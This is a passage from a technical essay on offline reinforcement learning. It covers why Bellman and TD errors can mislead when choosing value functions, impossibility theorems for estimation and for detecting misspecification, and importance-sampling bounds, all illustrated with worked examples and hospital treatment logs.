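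and the variance does not involve $h$. If glucose an hour from now has an unpredictable component with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, every model's squared error includes the same 100, and the ranking of the models is unaffected. A value function supplies part of its own label, because $y_f$ contains $f$. Each candidate therefore has its own noise term. Candidates that assign similar values to all possible next states get a low one, even if those states differ greatly in truth.

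The extra term is harmless when the next state is certain or when $\gamma=0$. Otherwise it can do harm, and more data will not remove it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same term for a variant of the Bellman equation used to infer rewards from observed choices, and notes that the term's gradient is nonzero at the true function. An optimiser that starts at the true function will therefore move away from it.

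### A wrong value function that wins

Suppose half of the logged transitions start at state x, give a reward of 0 and lead to A or B with equal probability. A quarter start at A, give a reward of 10 and end the episode. The remaining quarter start at B, give a reward of 0 and end the episode. Without discounting, the true values are 10 for A, 0 for B and 5 for x.

With the true values, every record from x compares 5 with either 10 or 0, for a squared error of 25. The records from A and B fit exactly, so the average squared error is 12.5. With values of 5, 7.5 and 2.5 for x, A and B, every record misses by 2.5, and the average falls to 6.25.

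| Candidate (x, A, B) | Squared Bellman error | Variance term | Squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values (5, 10, 0) | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Wrong values (5, 7.5, 2.5) | 3.125 | 3.125 | 6.25 |
| Flat values (5, 5, 5) | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The wrong values have the lowest score of any function on these three states. Even the flat function, which gives A and B the same value, ties with the true values. A policy that goes straight to A is worth 10, but the wrong values put it at 7.5, so an analyst comparing it with an alternative known to be worth 8 would choose the alternative.

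Misspecification does not cause the problem here, since the candidates can be any functions. With only three states, the analyst could fix the test by grouping the records from x and averaging what follows them. This works because x recurs, but hardly any state recurs in intensive-care records.

In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) measured how much the noise matters. They built a four-state problem with adjustable randomness and used squared TD error to choose among 30 candidate Q-functions. The chosen policies got rapidly worse as the randomness increased. In larger simulations, the same criterion worked well in a bicycle-balancing task with little noise and much worse in a noisy mobile-health task.

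### Two next states, or a second function class

Baird identified the problem in 1995 and proposed a remedy, which Jiang and Xie describe. It draws two independent next states from the same state and action, then multiplies the two TD errors instead of squaring one. The noise in the two draws is independent, so it averages out. For the true values at x, the product is 25 when both draws lead to the same state and $-25$ when they differ, which averages to the correct answer, zero. The double-sampling problem is named for this need for a second draw. A simulator can supply one, but a hospital can't, because it can't return a patient to nine o'clock and give the same dose again.

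The usual fix for logged data is to estimate the update by regression. The analyst picks a second function class $\mathcal G$, the helper class, and for each candidate $f$ finds the function $\hat g_f$ in $\mathcal G$ that best predicts $y_f$ from $(s,a)$. The Zitovsky group's method, Supervised Bellman Validation, then scores the candidate by the average of $(f-\hat g_f)^2$ on held-out records. The corrected loss in the previous section is similar, but uses $\mathcal F$ itself as the helper class.

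If the helper can give x, A and B separate values, it recovers the update (5, 10, 0) for both the true and the wrong candidate. The true candidate then correctly scores 0 and the wrong one 3.125. But if the helper class contains only constants, its best fit is 5 everywhere for each candidate in the table. The true candidate now scores 12.5, the wrong one 3.125 and the flat function a perfect 0.

So the repair has its own realisability assumption, that $\mathcal G$ contains $\mathcal T^\pi f$, or something close to it, for every candidate $f$. For a fixed candidate, the labels $y_f$ are also fixed, so fitting the helper is ordinary regression, and held-out error ranks helpers fairly. But it does not show whether the best helper tried is good enough. For the true candidate, the constant helper has a held-out squared error of 25 and the full helper has 12.5. An analyst who had tried only constants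 could not tell how much of the 25 was noise.

*Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the choice of helper class "another unsolved model selection problem". Zitovsky and colleagues are less concerned, because practitioners know how to tune a regression and the helper only has to predict one step ahead. This is easier than judging a long-run value directly, but the guarantee still depends on a function class that nobody can certify.

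Another approach avoids squaring the TD errors. The analyst multiplies each error by a test function of the state and action, called a critic, and checks that the average is zero. Without squaring, the noise averages out, so one next state is enough. The choice of critics matters in the same way as the choice of helper. In the example, the wrong values pass the check with a constant critic, because the errors at A and B cancel, but fail it with a critic that is 1 at A and 0 elsewhere. van der Laan and colleagues note that a restrictive critic class may fail to distinguish among candidates and that a richer one increases the statistical and computational burden.

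### Two candidates, one of them exactly right

Jiang and Xie reduce the difficulty to a case with two functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The analyst knows that one of them is exactly $Q^\pi$, but not which one. Even with good coverage, the standard methods cannot in general identify it unless the analyst also supplies a helper class that contains the updates of both functions.

FQE and the corrected loss can both fail on the zero-reward version of the two-state process, in which both states lead to state 2. Let $\gamma=0.95$, let half of the records start in each state, and let the candidates be the true function $(0,0)$ and the function $(1,2)$. The update of $(1,2)$ is $(1.9,1.9)$, which is much closer to $(1,2)$ than to zero, so FQE restricted to these two functions returns whichever one it started from. The corrected loss, with the same two functions as its helper class, is exactly zero for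 both. Squared TD error would identify the true function here because the next states are certain, but the x-A-B example shows that it can fail when they are random.

Selecting a value function and learning one are the same problem here. An estimator that worked whenever its class contained $Q^\pi$ could take $\{f_1,f_2\}$ as its class and return the right function, so without a selector, there is no such estimator either. Researchers have since built selectors that work under other conditions, which a later section on checks describes. The impossibility theorems in the next section limit what any of these selectors can achieve.

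In practice, the gap leaves FQE with settings that nobody can tune. An analyst may want FQE to choose among several trained policies, but FQE has its own network architecture and regularisation, and choosing those is again a choice among value functions. Zitovsky and colleagues used FQE to rank candidate policies in two tasks, with two choices of settings in each, and recorded the true performance of its top three on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.239 with one choice and 0.878 with the other in the bicycle task, and 0 and 0.984 in the mobile-health task. In three of the four runs, the top-ranked candidate had been trained with the same settings as FQE, so agreement between a policy's training method and its evaluation may be little evidence of the policy's quality.

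### Low Bellman error, large value error

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the Bellman error would be a poor guide to the value error (the distance from $f$ to $Q^\pi$) even if the double-sampling problem were solved and the analyst could compute the Bellman error exactly at every logged pair.

Part of their argument holds even with unlimited data. Write $\Delta$ for the value error at the current pair and $\Delta'$ for the value error at the next one. Subtracting the Bellman equation for $Q^\pi$ gives

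$$\text{Bellman error of } f=\Delta-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Delta'],$$

so errors of the same sign on the two sides largely cancel. At $\gamma=0.99$, an estimate that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. An estimate that is off by 1 in a random direction at each pair has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, a hundred times larger, for the same average value error. This is the wrong way round for estimating $J(\pi)$, because random errors tend to average out over the starting states while a constant bias passes straight through. In general, Fujimoto and colleagues show, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 along the target policy's path is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

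The problem is worse when the data lack a state-action pair that the target policy can reach. Some function then satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on every logged transition but has an arbitrarily large error. For example, suppose that $s_0$ leads to $s_1$, all rewards are zero, and the log contains only the transition out of $s_0$. The true value is zero, but setting $f(s_0)=C$ and $f(s_1)=C/\gamma$ satisfies the Bellman equation on the data for any $C$.

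To see whether this happens outside constructed examples, the researchers used five simulated robot-control tasks. The simulator and target policies were deterministic, so the TD error was identical to the Bellman error and the double-sampling problem did not arise. The target policy in each task was a fully trained agent, and the data came from noisier versions of that agent. The noise level set both the chance of a random action and the spread of the noise added to the other actions. The researchers compared FQE with a method that minimises the squared Bellman error directly. The results below are for the highest noise level, 0.5, and give value error as a fraction of the average true value.

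| Task | Direct minimisation: squared Bellman error | Direct minimisation: value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

An analyst who chose the estimate with the lower Bellman error would pick the worse one in all five tasks. In Humanoid, FQE had nearly 7,000 times the squared Bellman error of direct minimisation but about a sixth of its value error. The two errors can also move in opposite directions. As the noise in the HalfCheetah data rose from 0.1 to 0.5, direct minimisation's squared Bellman error fell from 2.02 to 0.09 while its value error rose from 0.36 to 0.50.

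Actions missing from the log explain much of this. With data from the target policy, direct minimisation had value errors of at most 0.16. With data from a noisier policy, the log often lacks the next action in the Bellman equation, and the method can adjust the value of that action until the equation balances. FQE cannot do this because it holds its targets fixed during each regression. It depends on the network generalising sensibly to the missing actions, which happened in these tasks but may not in others. FQE's success does not provide a test either, since Fujimoto and colleagues found that its training loss tracked value error no better than the Bellman error did.

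Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated among functions trained by the same algorithm on the target policy's own data. Bellman error is therefore unreliable mainly when analysts compare different kinds of estimate or use data from another policy, and offline analysts usually have to do one or both.

### What later work made of the criticism

Zitovsky and colleagues, writing partly in reply, argue that earlier studies gave up on Bellman errors too soon because those studies estimated the errors badly, used data with too little variety, or compared only poor candidates. Their own method did well on four Atari games, with up to 100 candidate Q-functions per dataset. On a scale where 0% means picking the five worst policies and 100% the five best, it scored 81% on Breakout, against 64% for squared TD error and 41% for FQE. On Seaquest the figures were 65%, 47% and 34%. FQE was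 slightly ahead on Pong, but it required so much computation that the researchers ran it on only one dataset per game, with standard settings.

These scores measure the choice of a good policy, which is an easier goal than an accurate value for it. They also depend on conditions that an analyst may not be able to confirm. If $\epsilon$ is a candidate's estimated root-mean-square Bellman error, $\delta$ the error of that estimate and $\psi$ the frequency of the rarest state-action pair in the data, the method's theory bounds the root-mean-square value error by

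$$\frac{\epsilon+\delta}{\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

When $\gamma=0.99$ and the rarest pair makes up one record in 10,000, the multiplier is 10,000. At least one candidate must also have a low Bellman error. Among the high-error candidates in the four-state problem, the one with the lowest Bellman error gave a return of 0.185, while the best available gave 0.953. In the Atari games, where the helper was a deep network, the computation took almost a week per dataset on six high-end graphics processors.

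More recent papers largely accept the criticism and work around it. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) cites it alongside an earlier finding by Geist and colleagues that, in policy search, the Bellman error is a poor proxy unless the data match the optimal policy's occupancy. In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026) mix the one-step Bellman error with a two-step version, which looks two transitions ahead. At $\gamma=0.99$, moving entirely to two steps cuts the worst-case amplification from 100 to about 50, but makes the estimates noisier because each term needs a product of two importance ratios. They also learn their critics from the data, and acknowledge that small tested averages need not imply small value error unless the critic class is rich enough. The best mixture depends on the process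 and the function class, and they describe choosing it from offline data as a difficult model-selection problem.

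## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

An impossibility theorem applies to every method, whereas the failures described so far belong to particular ones. FQE can diverge, LSTD can return a wrong answer, and squared TD error can be lower for a wrong function than for the right one, but a better method might avoid all of these problems. The usual proof of an impossibility theorem constructs processes that generate almost identical logs but give the target policy different values. Any estimate computed from such logs will be wrong for at least one of the processes.

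Impossibility arguments can support two different claims. The estimation claim is that no method can estimate $J(\pi)$ accurately from a feasible amount of data, even when the function class contains the true Q-function and the data cover the target policy. The detection claim is that the class may lack the true Q-function and no test on the logs can reveal this. The main published theorems concern estimation, but an analyst deciding whether to trust a function class needs an answer about detection. A small example provides one.

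### Two worlds that produce the same log

Every episode begins in the same start state, where the actions are left and right and the reward is 0. Either action leads to one of $10^{12}$ middle states, which gives a reward of 0 or 1 and ends the episode. Before data collection begins, a coin toss for each middle state assigns it to left or right. Each action leads to one of the states assigned to it, all with equal probability. The target policy always goes left, the behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability, and there is no discounting.

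In the fresh-coin world, a new toss of a fair coin sets the reward to 0 or 1 on every visit to a middle state, so every state and the target policy have value 1/2. In the fixed-reward world, a middle state always gives a reward of 1 if left leads to it and 0 if right does, so the target policy has value 1. The analyst's function class contains a single function, which assigns 1/2 to everything. This function is exactly right in the fresh-coin world, but it undervalues the target policy by 1/2 in the fixed-reward world.

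The log contains $10^5$ transitions, each drawn separately. Half begin in the start state and record an action and the middle state it led to. The other half begin in a random middle state and record its reward. Coverage is good in both worlds, with a density ratio of about 2 throughout.

Only a middle state that appears in more than one record can help tell the worlds apart. For example, a state that lies behind left and pays 0 rules out the fixed-payment world. The log contains about $5\times10^9$ pairs of records, and each pair shares a middle state with probability $10^{-12}$, so the expected number of repeats is 0.005. Without a repeat, every payment looks like a fair coin toss, whether it was drawn at the time or fixed in advance, so the two worlds generate logs with exactly the same probabilities.

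If a test for misspecification raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in the fresh-coin world, it detects the misspecification in the fixed-payment world at most 5.5% of the time, averaged over the ways that world's coins could have fallen. Using a different statistic or a richer helper class cannot raise this limit. The prediction of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 in both worlds, but that error is all noise in the fresh-coin world and all misspecification in the fixed-payment world.

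Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, prove a general result of this kind. They ask how narrow a confidence interval for the mean outcome $\mathbb E[Y\mid X]$ can be if it must be valid for every distribution of features $X$ and outcomes $Y$ between 0 and 1. A value function is a mean of this kind. Let $M$ be the effective number of feature values, meaning the fewest values that account for most of the probability. For noisy outcomes, the expected length of the interval is at least a constant times

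$$\min\Big\{\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}},\,1\Big\}.$$

The interval can therefore shrink only if $M$ is well below $n^2$. With $10^5$ records the threshold is $10^{10}$, so the example's $10^{12}$ states are too many. $M$ may still be much larger than $n$. With $10^8$ values and $10^5$ records, most values never appear in the log, but about 50 pairs of records share a value, and Lee and Barber's method uses such repeats to separate noise from error. If the features are continuous measurements that never repeat exactly, there is no such threshold. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) derives a lower bound for yes-or-no outcomes that does not depend on the sample size.

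An analyst can avoid the theorem by assuming that similar states have similar values. Lee and Barber note that if the mean is smooth to a known degree $\beta$ in $d$ features, an interval of length about $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ is possible. For $\beta=1$, which roughly means a bounded slope, and $10^5$ records, the length is 0.02 with one feature and 0.38 with ten, ignoring constants. These lengths require knowing $\beta$ in advance, so the analyst has replaced one assumption about the function with another.

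Whole trajectories would quickly reveal the fixed-payment world. There, every episode that starts with left ends with a payment of 1, while in the fresh-coin world twenty such episodes would all pay 1 only about once in a million times. Theorists often assume separately drawn transitions because this simplifies the proofs, but hospital records follow the same patient from hour to hour. It therefore matters in practice how far the impossibility results extend to trajectories.

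### Keeping the function class small

The two-world example does not prove the estimation claim. To satisfy realisability in the fixed-payment world, the class would need a separate function for every way the coins could have fallen, or $2^{10^{12}}$ functions. The usual error bounds grow with $\log|\mathcal F|$, here about $7\times10^{11}$, so nobody would expect $10^5$ records to be enough. A convincing theorem about estimation has to show that the data can fail to reveal the answer even when the class is small.

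Earlier theorems showed that realisability is not enough, but they assumed weaker forms of coverage. Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade (2020) studied value functions that are linear in $d$ features. They proved that realisability does not make efficient learning possible, even with data that vary in every feature direction. Philip Amortila, Nan Jiang and Tengyang Xie (2020) found processes with only two states in which even unlimited data do not identify the best policy. Andrea Zanette (2021) gave a somewhat more general lower bound for linear functions. None of these results assumes a bounded density ratio, and in Zanette's processes no dataset could provide one for every policy, so inadequate coverage could still explain the failures.

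In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) ruled out that explanation and proved Chen and Jiang's 2019 conjecture. In their construction, an analyst must choose between two actions in a start state. Action 1 leads to a state W whose reward is known. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden subset of the intermediate states, called the planted states. Planted states lead to X or Y, and unplanted states lead to Z or Y. Once the process reaches W, X, Y or Z, it stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step. The reward is 1 in X and 0 in Y.

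There are two families of such processes, and within a family only the choice of planted states varies.

| | Low-value family | High-value family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Overall shares of X, Y and Z after a random intermediate state | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
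| Value of action 2 at $\gamma=0.95$ | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The rewards in Z make planted and unplanted states equally valuable, so the choice of planted states does not affect the value function. Each family therefore has one Q-function, although it contains exponentially many processes. A class with these two functions satisfies realisability for every process, and for every policy too, because actions matter only in the start state. But a complete class would need a separate function for each possible planted set.

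In the data, 1/8 of the records start in the start state, 1/2 in a random intermediate state and 3/8 in W, X or Y. None starts in Z, whose reward would identify the family. Coverage still holds, because no policy can reach an unplanted state and so none can reach Z. The density ratio is at most 16 for every policy at every step.

An analyst who knew which states were planted could determine the answer from the share of them that lead to X. A record of action 2 reveals one planted state, but when there are many states, the data will probably contain no record of what follows that one. The overall shares of X, Y and Z are the same in both families. Foster and colleagues prove that with fewer than a constant times $S^{1/3}$ records, where $S$ is the number of states, every algorithm chooses badly on some process in the construction, with an expected loss that is a constant fraction of the largest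 possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The result also applies to evaluation. At $\gamma=0.95$, action 1 is worth 6.8 in both families, while action 2 is worth either 4.5 or 9.0. A method that could reliably distinguish these two values would also reveal which action to choose, so it too needs at least order $S^{1/3}$ records. The difficulty arises only offline, because someone who could take action 2 in the real process would learn its value from a number of trials that does not depend on $S$.

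The lower bound is polynomial in the number of states, $S$, but it grows only as the cube root. The proof shows that the two families' logs, averaged over the planted sets, remain hard to tell apart up to $(S-5)^{1/3}/20$ records. With $10^{12}$ states this is 500 records, and reaching $10^5$ records takes about $8\times10^{18}$ states. Ten patient readings with 100 distinguishable levels each give $10^{20}$ combinations, though most would never occur. In this construction, repeated states would make the two families distinguishable after order $\sqrt S$ records, so the number of records required lies somewhere between order $S^{1/3}$ and order $\sqrt S$.

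Estimation is hard in this construction for two reasons. First, the log contains unplanted states that the target policy never visits, and these irrelevant records hide the relevant ones. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. If all the intermediate records came from planted states, estimation would be trivial. Second, actions have random outcomes. When outcomes are deterministic, the double-sampling problem disappears, and minimising the Bellman error succeeds under realisability and coverage alone.

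The same construction also supports the detection claim. If the analyst's class contains only the low-value function, realisability holds throughout the low-value family and fails throughout the high-value family. A reliable test for misspecification would therefore reveal which family the log came from, which the theorem shows is impossible with small logs. At the log sizes covered by the proof, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the failure at most 55% of the time on average. This bound is weaker than the 5.5% bound in the two-world example, but it applies to a problem in which adding one function to the class would restore realisability.

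### Data that a policy could have produced

A log that includes unreachable states could come from a simulator or a designed experiment, but not from a hospital following some policy. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem in which all the data come from states that policies do reach. They stack many layers of planted and unplanted states. Unplanted states in one layer lead to planted states in the next, and only the last layer leads to Z. Z is then reachable, but so rarely that the log almost certainly omits its reward. With coverage bounded by $C\geq64$, every algorithm fails on some process if it has fewer than a constant times

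$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\;2^{C/32},\;2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}$$

records. At $C=64$ the middle term is only 4, and it does not reach a million until $C=640$. The theorem thus shows that coverage and realisability do not guarantee a sample size polynomial in $C$ and the horizon, but it says little about problems with a density ratio below 100.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that these data are still unnatural because they come only from a mixture of the first two steps of an episode. They study evaluation directly, using episodes of fixed length $H$ and requiring the log to cover every step. Their realisability assumption concerns only the target policy's Q-function.

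Their analysis starts from what an analyst can do with states that never repeat. If every function in the class gives two states the same values, the class offers no way to tell them apart, and a log in which each appears once offers none either. The best the analyst can do is treat them as one state. Merging all such states into groups gives what Jia and colleagues call the aggregated transition model. For a target policy that always takes the action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$, the chance of moving from group $G$ to group $G'$ in this model is

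$$\bar P(G'\mid G)=\frac{\sum_{s\in G}d^D(s,\pi(s))\,P(G'\mid s,\pi(s))}{\sum_{s\in G}d^D(s,\pi(s))}.$$

The aggregated model averages the true transition probabilities over the states in each group, with weights from the logged data. If the target policy visits the states within a group in different proportions from the log, the model's transitions between groups can be quite different from those of the real process.

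Their example has only three kinds of state: L, M and N. The target policy's action leads from L to M, from M to N, and from N to N, so the target policy is in N from the third step on. Under the other action, half of the L states stay L, half of the M states stay M, and the rest move to N. The behaviour policy takes the target's action only once in $H^2$ times. The function class cannot distinguish L from M, and L is much more common in the log.

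Suppose $H=20$. In the log, L outnumbers M by at least six to one at every step, so most logged uses of the target's action from the merged group start in L and end in M, which is still inside the group. In the aggregated model, the target policy therefore stays in the group with probability of at least 86% per step. By the tenth step, the model still places more than 11% of the target's episodes there, although none are actually there. Only about 0.1% of the logged episodes remain in the group by then, so the log has very little information about a region that seems important to anyone who cannot separate L from M.

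Jia and colleagues measure this by the aggregated concentrability $\bar C$, the largest ratio of the target policy's occupancy in the aggregated model to the corresponding data frequency, ignoring parts of the model whose occupancy is below the desired precision $\varepsilon$. They prove that some problems require at least order $\bar C/\varepsilon$ records, up to logarithmic factors. In the three-state example, the ordinary density ratio is of order $H^3$, but $\bar C$ grows exponentially in $H$. They turn the example into a hard problem by replacing each kind of state with a large block of distinct states and using a class of two functions that does not separate the L block from the M block.

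They also give a matching kind of guarantee. An algorithm that merges states in this way estimates the value to within order $\varepsilon$ from

$$n=O\Big(\frac{\bar C\,H^6\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}\Big)$$

records, where $\bar C$ is now the largest value over all pairs of functions in the class. The powers of $\varepsilon$ do not match the lower bound, but both results depend on $\bar C$ where the standard theory uses the ordinary density ratio.

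### Do whole trajectories help?

Foster and colleagues left open whether their lower bounds still hold when the data contain whole trajectories. Trajectories make the problems built from the three-state example easier, because two consecutive actions and the state that follows them reveal the hidden group. Jia and colleagues show that the bounds still hold by changing the process so that trajectories no longer reveal the group.

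1. They repeat each step of the original process $K$ times before the process moves on.
2. During the first $K-1$ repetitions, the target's action leaves the state unchanged. The other action replaces it with a random state from the log's distribution at that step.
3. The behaviour policy tosses a coin at each of these repetitions. With $K=11$, it chooses the other action at least once in 99.9% of cases, which breaks the link between the state's past and its future.
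4. The target policy never takes the other action, so its value does not change. The density ratio at most doubles.

A logged trajectory in the new process is then almost equivalent to a set of separately drawn transitions, so a method that worked on such trajectories would also solve the original problem. Some problems therefore require a number of trajectories exponential in $H$, even though the density ratio is of order $H^3$ and the class contains only two functions, one of which is the target policy's Q-function.

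The same trick makes the two-world example work again. Twenty waiting steps now separate the arrival in a middle state from its reward. At each one, "keep" leaves the state alone and "shuffle" draws a new one from all $10^{12}$. The target policy always chooses "keep", the behaviour policy chooses each action with probability one half, and the density ratio rises from 2 to 4. A trajectory connects its first action to the reward only if the behaviour policy chooses "keep" twenty times in a row, which happens about once in a million trajectories. A log of $10^5$ trajectories will usually contain none, and informative repeats across trajectories remain rare, so the analyst again has no way to discover that the class is wrong.

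No hospital treatment replaces a patient's condition with that of a random other patient. The effect of early treatment may fade, but it usually still influences later readings. The trajectory theorem also concerns very precise estimates. For values between −1 and 1 and $H=20$, it rules out efficient estimation to within 1/4,800 and leaves open whether an error of 0.01 is achievable. The theorem disproves a general guarantee but does not show that trajectories are useless in a particular hospital.

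A stronger assumption about the function class makes trajectories useful in theory as well. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* assumes that the Q-function of every policy, including policies nobody would consider, is linear in $d$ known features. The data must cover all policies with a density ratio of at most $C_0$, and the analyst must know the behaviour policy. An estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth then needs a number of trajectories of order

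$$\frac{C_0^5H^7d^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Since the two functions in Foster and colleagues' construction can serve as the features of a linear class, their lower bound already applies under this assumption when the data are separate transitions. The trajectories make the difference.

The method skips states where the choice of action hardly matters. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while the other gives 0.5 now and leads to another 0.5 later. Both are worth 1 under every policy, so a linear class can realise their values with identical features. But those features cannot represent the difference in immediate reward, so completeness may fail. The method therefore follows the logged trajectory through such states, adding up the rewards, until it reaches a state where the choice matters. With the right states skipped, completeness holds and a version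 of FQE works. The analyst does not know which states to skip, so the algorithm searches over many possible skipping rules and selects one that has little effect on the target policy's estimated value in the logged states.

The guarantee is of little direct use so far. With $C_0=2$, $H=20$, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$ on a scale from 0 to 20, the formula gives about $4\times10^{13}$ trajectories before constants, and nobody knows a computationally efficient way to run the algorithm. Foster and colleagues' theorems also leave open what trajectories can achieve when the class contains every policy's Q-function but is not linear. Che found no theoretical work on a close variant, in which the data cover only one policy, and suspects that the answer is positive.

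### Choosing a policy is a different problem

Several recent impossibility results concern learning a good policy and do not apply to evaluating a given one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) assumes that the class contains the optimal policy's Q-function and is complete under the Bellman optimality update. This update values each next state by the action the candidate function rates highest there, instead of by a fixed policy's actions. The data cover the optimal policy but need not cover others. Even under these assumptions, the number of records needed to choose a good policy can grow with $\sqrt S$.

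The construction starts with a choice between two actions whose immediate rewards differ by a tiny amount $\Delta$. The better action leads to a state where the logged follow-up action has a high reward. The other leads to a state where an equally good follow-up action is missing from the log and another untried action carries a heavy penalty. The two first actions have nearly the same optimal value, so the learner cannot use that value to determine which one is safe. To find out, the learner needs either on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records or enough repeated states to trace where each action leads. A version of the result with trajectories has a similar form, with an additional limit that is exponential in the horizon.

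The standard bound shows that realisability, completeness under the target policy's own update, and coverage of that policy are enough for evaluation, so the 2026 result does not change that guarantee. The result matters to an analyst who wants to use the logs both to find a policy and to justify it, because accurate value estimates alone do not make the choice of policy safe.

### What the worst case leaves open

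*On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats a function class as a restriction on which processes are possible. A lower bound then describes the hardest process that the restriction allows. For any estimator, one can choose an allowed process on which it does badly. The theorems do not show how common such processes are, and FQE may be accurate on most of the problems that people face in practice.

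The hard processes have little in common with physiology, because which states are planted, or have a reward of 1, is random and unrelated to anything measurable about them. In patients, a glucose reading of 150 usually has similar consequences to one of 151, so an analyst can learn from near-repeats even when exact repeats never occur. This helps only to the extent that the chosen features capture what matters. Two patients with similar recorded readings may differ in ways that affect their response, much like the L and M states that the function class could not separate.

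The size of the problem also depends on the function class. Jia and colleagues note that $\bar C$ can be exponentially larger than the ordinary density ratio, but can also be smaller. If the class merges all states at each step into one group, $\bar C$ is 1. They add that "not all MDPs are the worst-case" and ask which realistic assumptions would let analysts benefit from trajectories. Unlike the true occupancy, the aggregated model is built from averages over logged records, so an analyst could estimate $\bar C$ from the log when there are few groups. A small value would support the estimate of the policy's value if the class contains the true Q-function, a condition the log may be unable to test.

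More data would eventually resolve any of the examples with finitely many states and full coverage, since every state would recur. But Jiang and Xie warn that results about unlimited data can hide an exponential sample requirement. A hospital with $10^5$ records is little better off if the answer would emerge after $10^{12}$ records than if it never would. The hospital may not have a hard case, but a class that passes every test on the hospital's logs could still be wrong. To rule that out, the analyst needs knowledge from outside the logs, such as established physiology or results from patients treated under the new policy.

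## Do other estimators avoid the assumption, or exchange it for another?

Importance sampling avoids the realisability assumption if the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probability of choosing each logged action. A company that randomises its own recommendations can record these probabilities. Other estimators still need a class that contains the true density ratio, transition probabilities or Q-function.

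### Lower bounds from known logging probabilities

Importance sampling pays for this freedom in variance, so an analyst who wants a guarantee has to bound the error that the variance can cause. Let $X_i$ be the reweighted return of trajectory $i$, with total rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Standard inequalities such as Hoeffding's depend on the largest value $X_i$ could take, which grows exponentially with the horizon. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, removed this dependence by capping each return at a threshold $c$. Let $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$, with mean $\bar Y$ and sample variance $\hat V$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's rescaled value is at least

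$$\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Capping returns can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average also holds for the uncapped one. The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using one twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound from the rest.

A test of the bound used 100,000 trajectories from mountain car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The largest possible reweighted return was about 2.5 billion, the largest observed was 316, and the average was 0.191. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, and the capped version gave 0.154.

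The bound still holds when coverage fails. If the target policy takes actions that the behaviour policy never takes, the estimate omits their returns, which can only lower it because returns are non-negative. But the bound may be too low to be useful. In the coin-toss problem with 20 steps and 1,000 trajectories, every reweighted return is almost certainly 0, so with $c=1$ the bound is −0.009, while the true rescaled value is 1. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports the same behaviour in its experiments, where the bound stayed just below zero at all six sample sizes, and notes that a tight bound can require $10^7$ trajectories.

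Hospitals do not record the probability that clinicians would choose each dose, so an analyst has to estimate it from the same logs. The errors multiply across steps. If every estimated probability is 5% too low, the importance weight for a 20-step trajectory is 2.8 times too large. The analyst now has to assume that the clinicians' policy is realisable, instead of assuming that the Q-function is.

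### Density ratios and a class of critics

A density-ratio method gives each state-action pair one weight instead of weighting whole sequences of actions. With the true ratio $w^\pi=d^\pi/d^D$,

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_D\big[w^\pi(s,a)\,r\big].$$

The ratio is unknown, but it satisfies a balance condition for every function $f$, because the target policy's occupancy consists of its starting pairs and whatever follows from the pairs it visits. The violation of this condition by a candidate $w$ is

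$$L(w,f)=(1-\gamma)J_f(\pi)-\mathbb E_D\big[w(s,a)\,(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',\pi))\big].$$

Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, choose the $w$ in a ratio class $\mathcal W$ whose worst violation over a critic class $\mathcal F$ is smallest. If $Q^\pi$ is in $\mathcal F$, or is a weighted average of functions in it, then with unlimited data the resulting estimate $J_{\hat w}$ satisfies

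$$|J_{\hat w}-J(\pi)|\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{w\in\mathcal W}\max_{f\in\mathcal F}|L(w,f)|.$$

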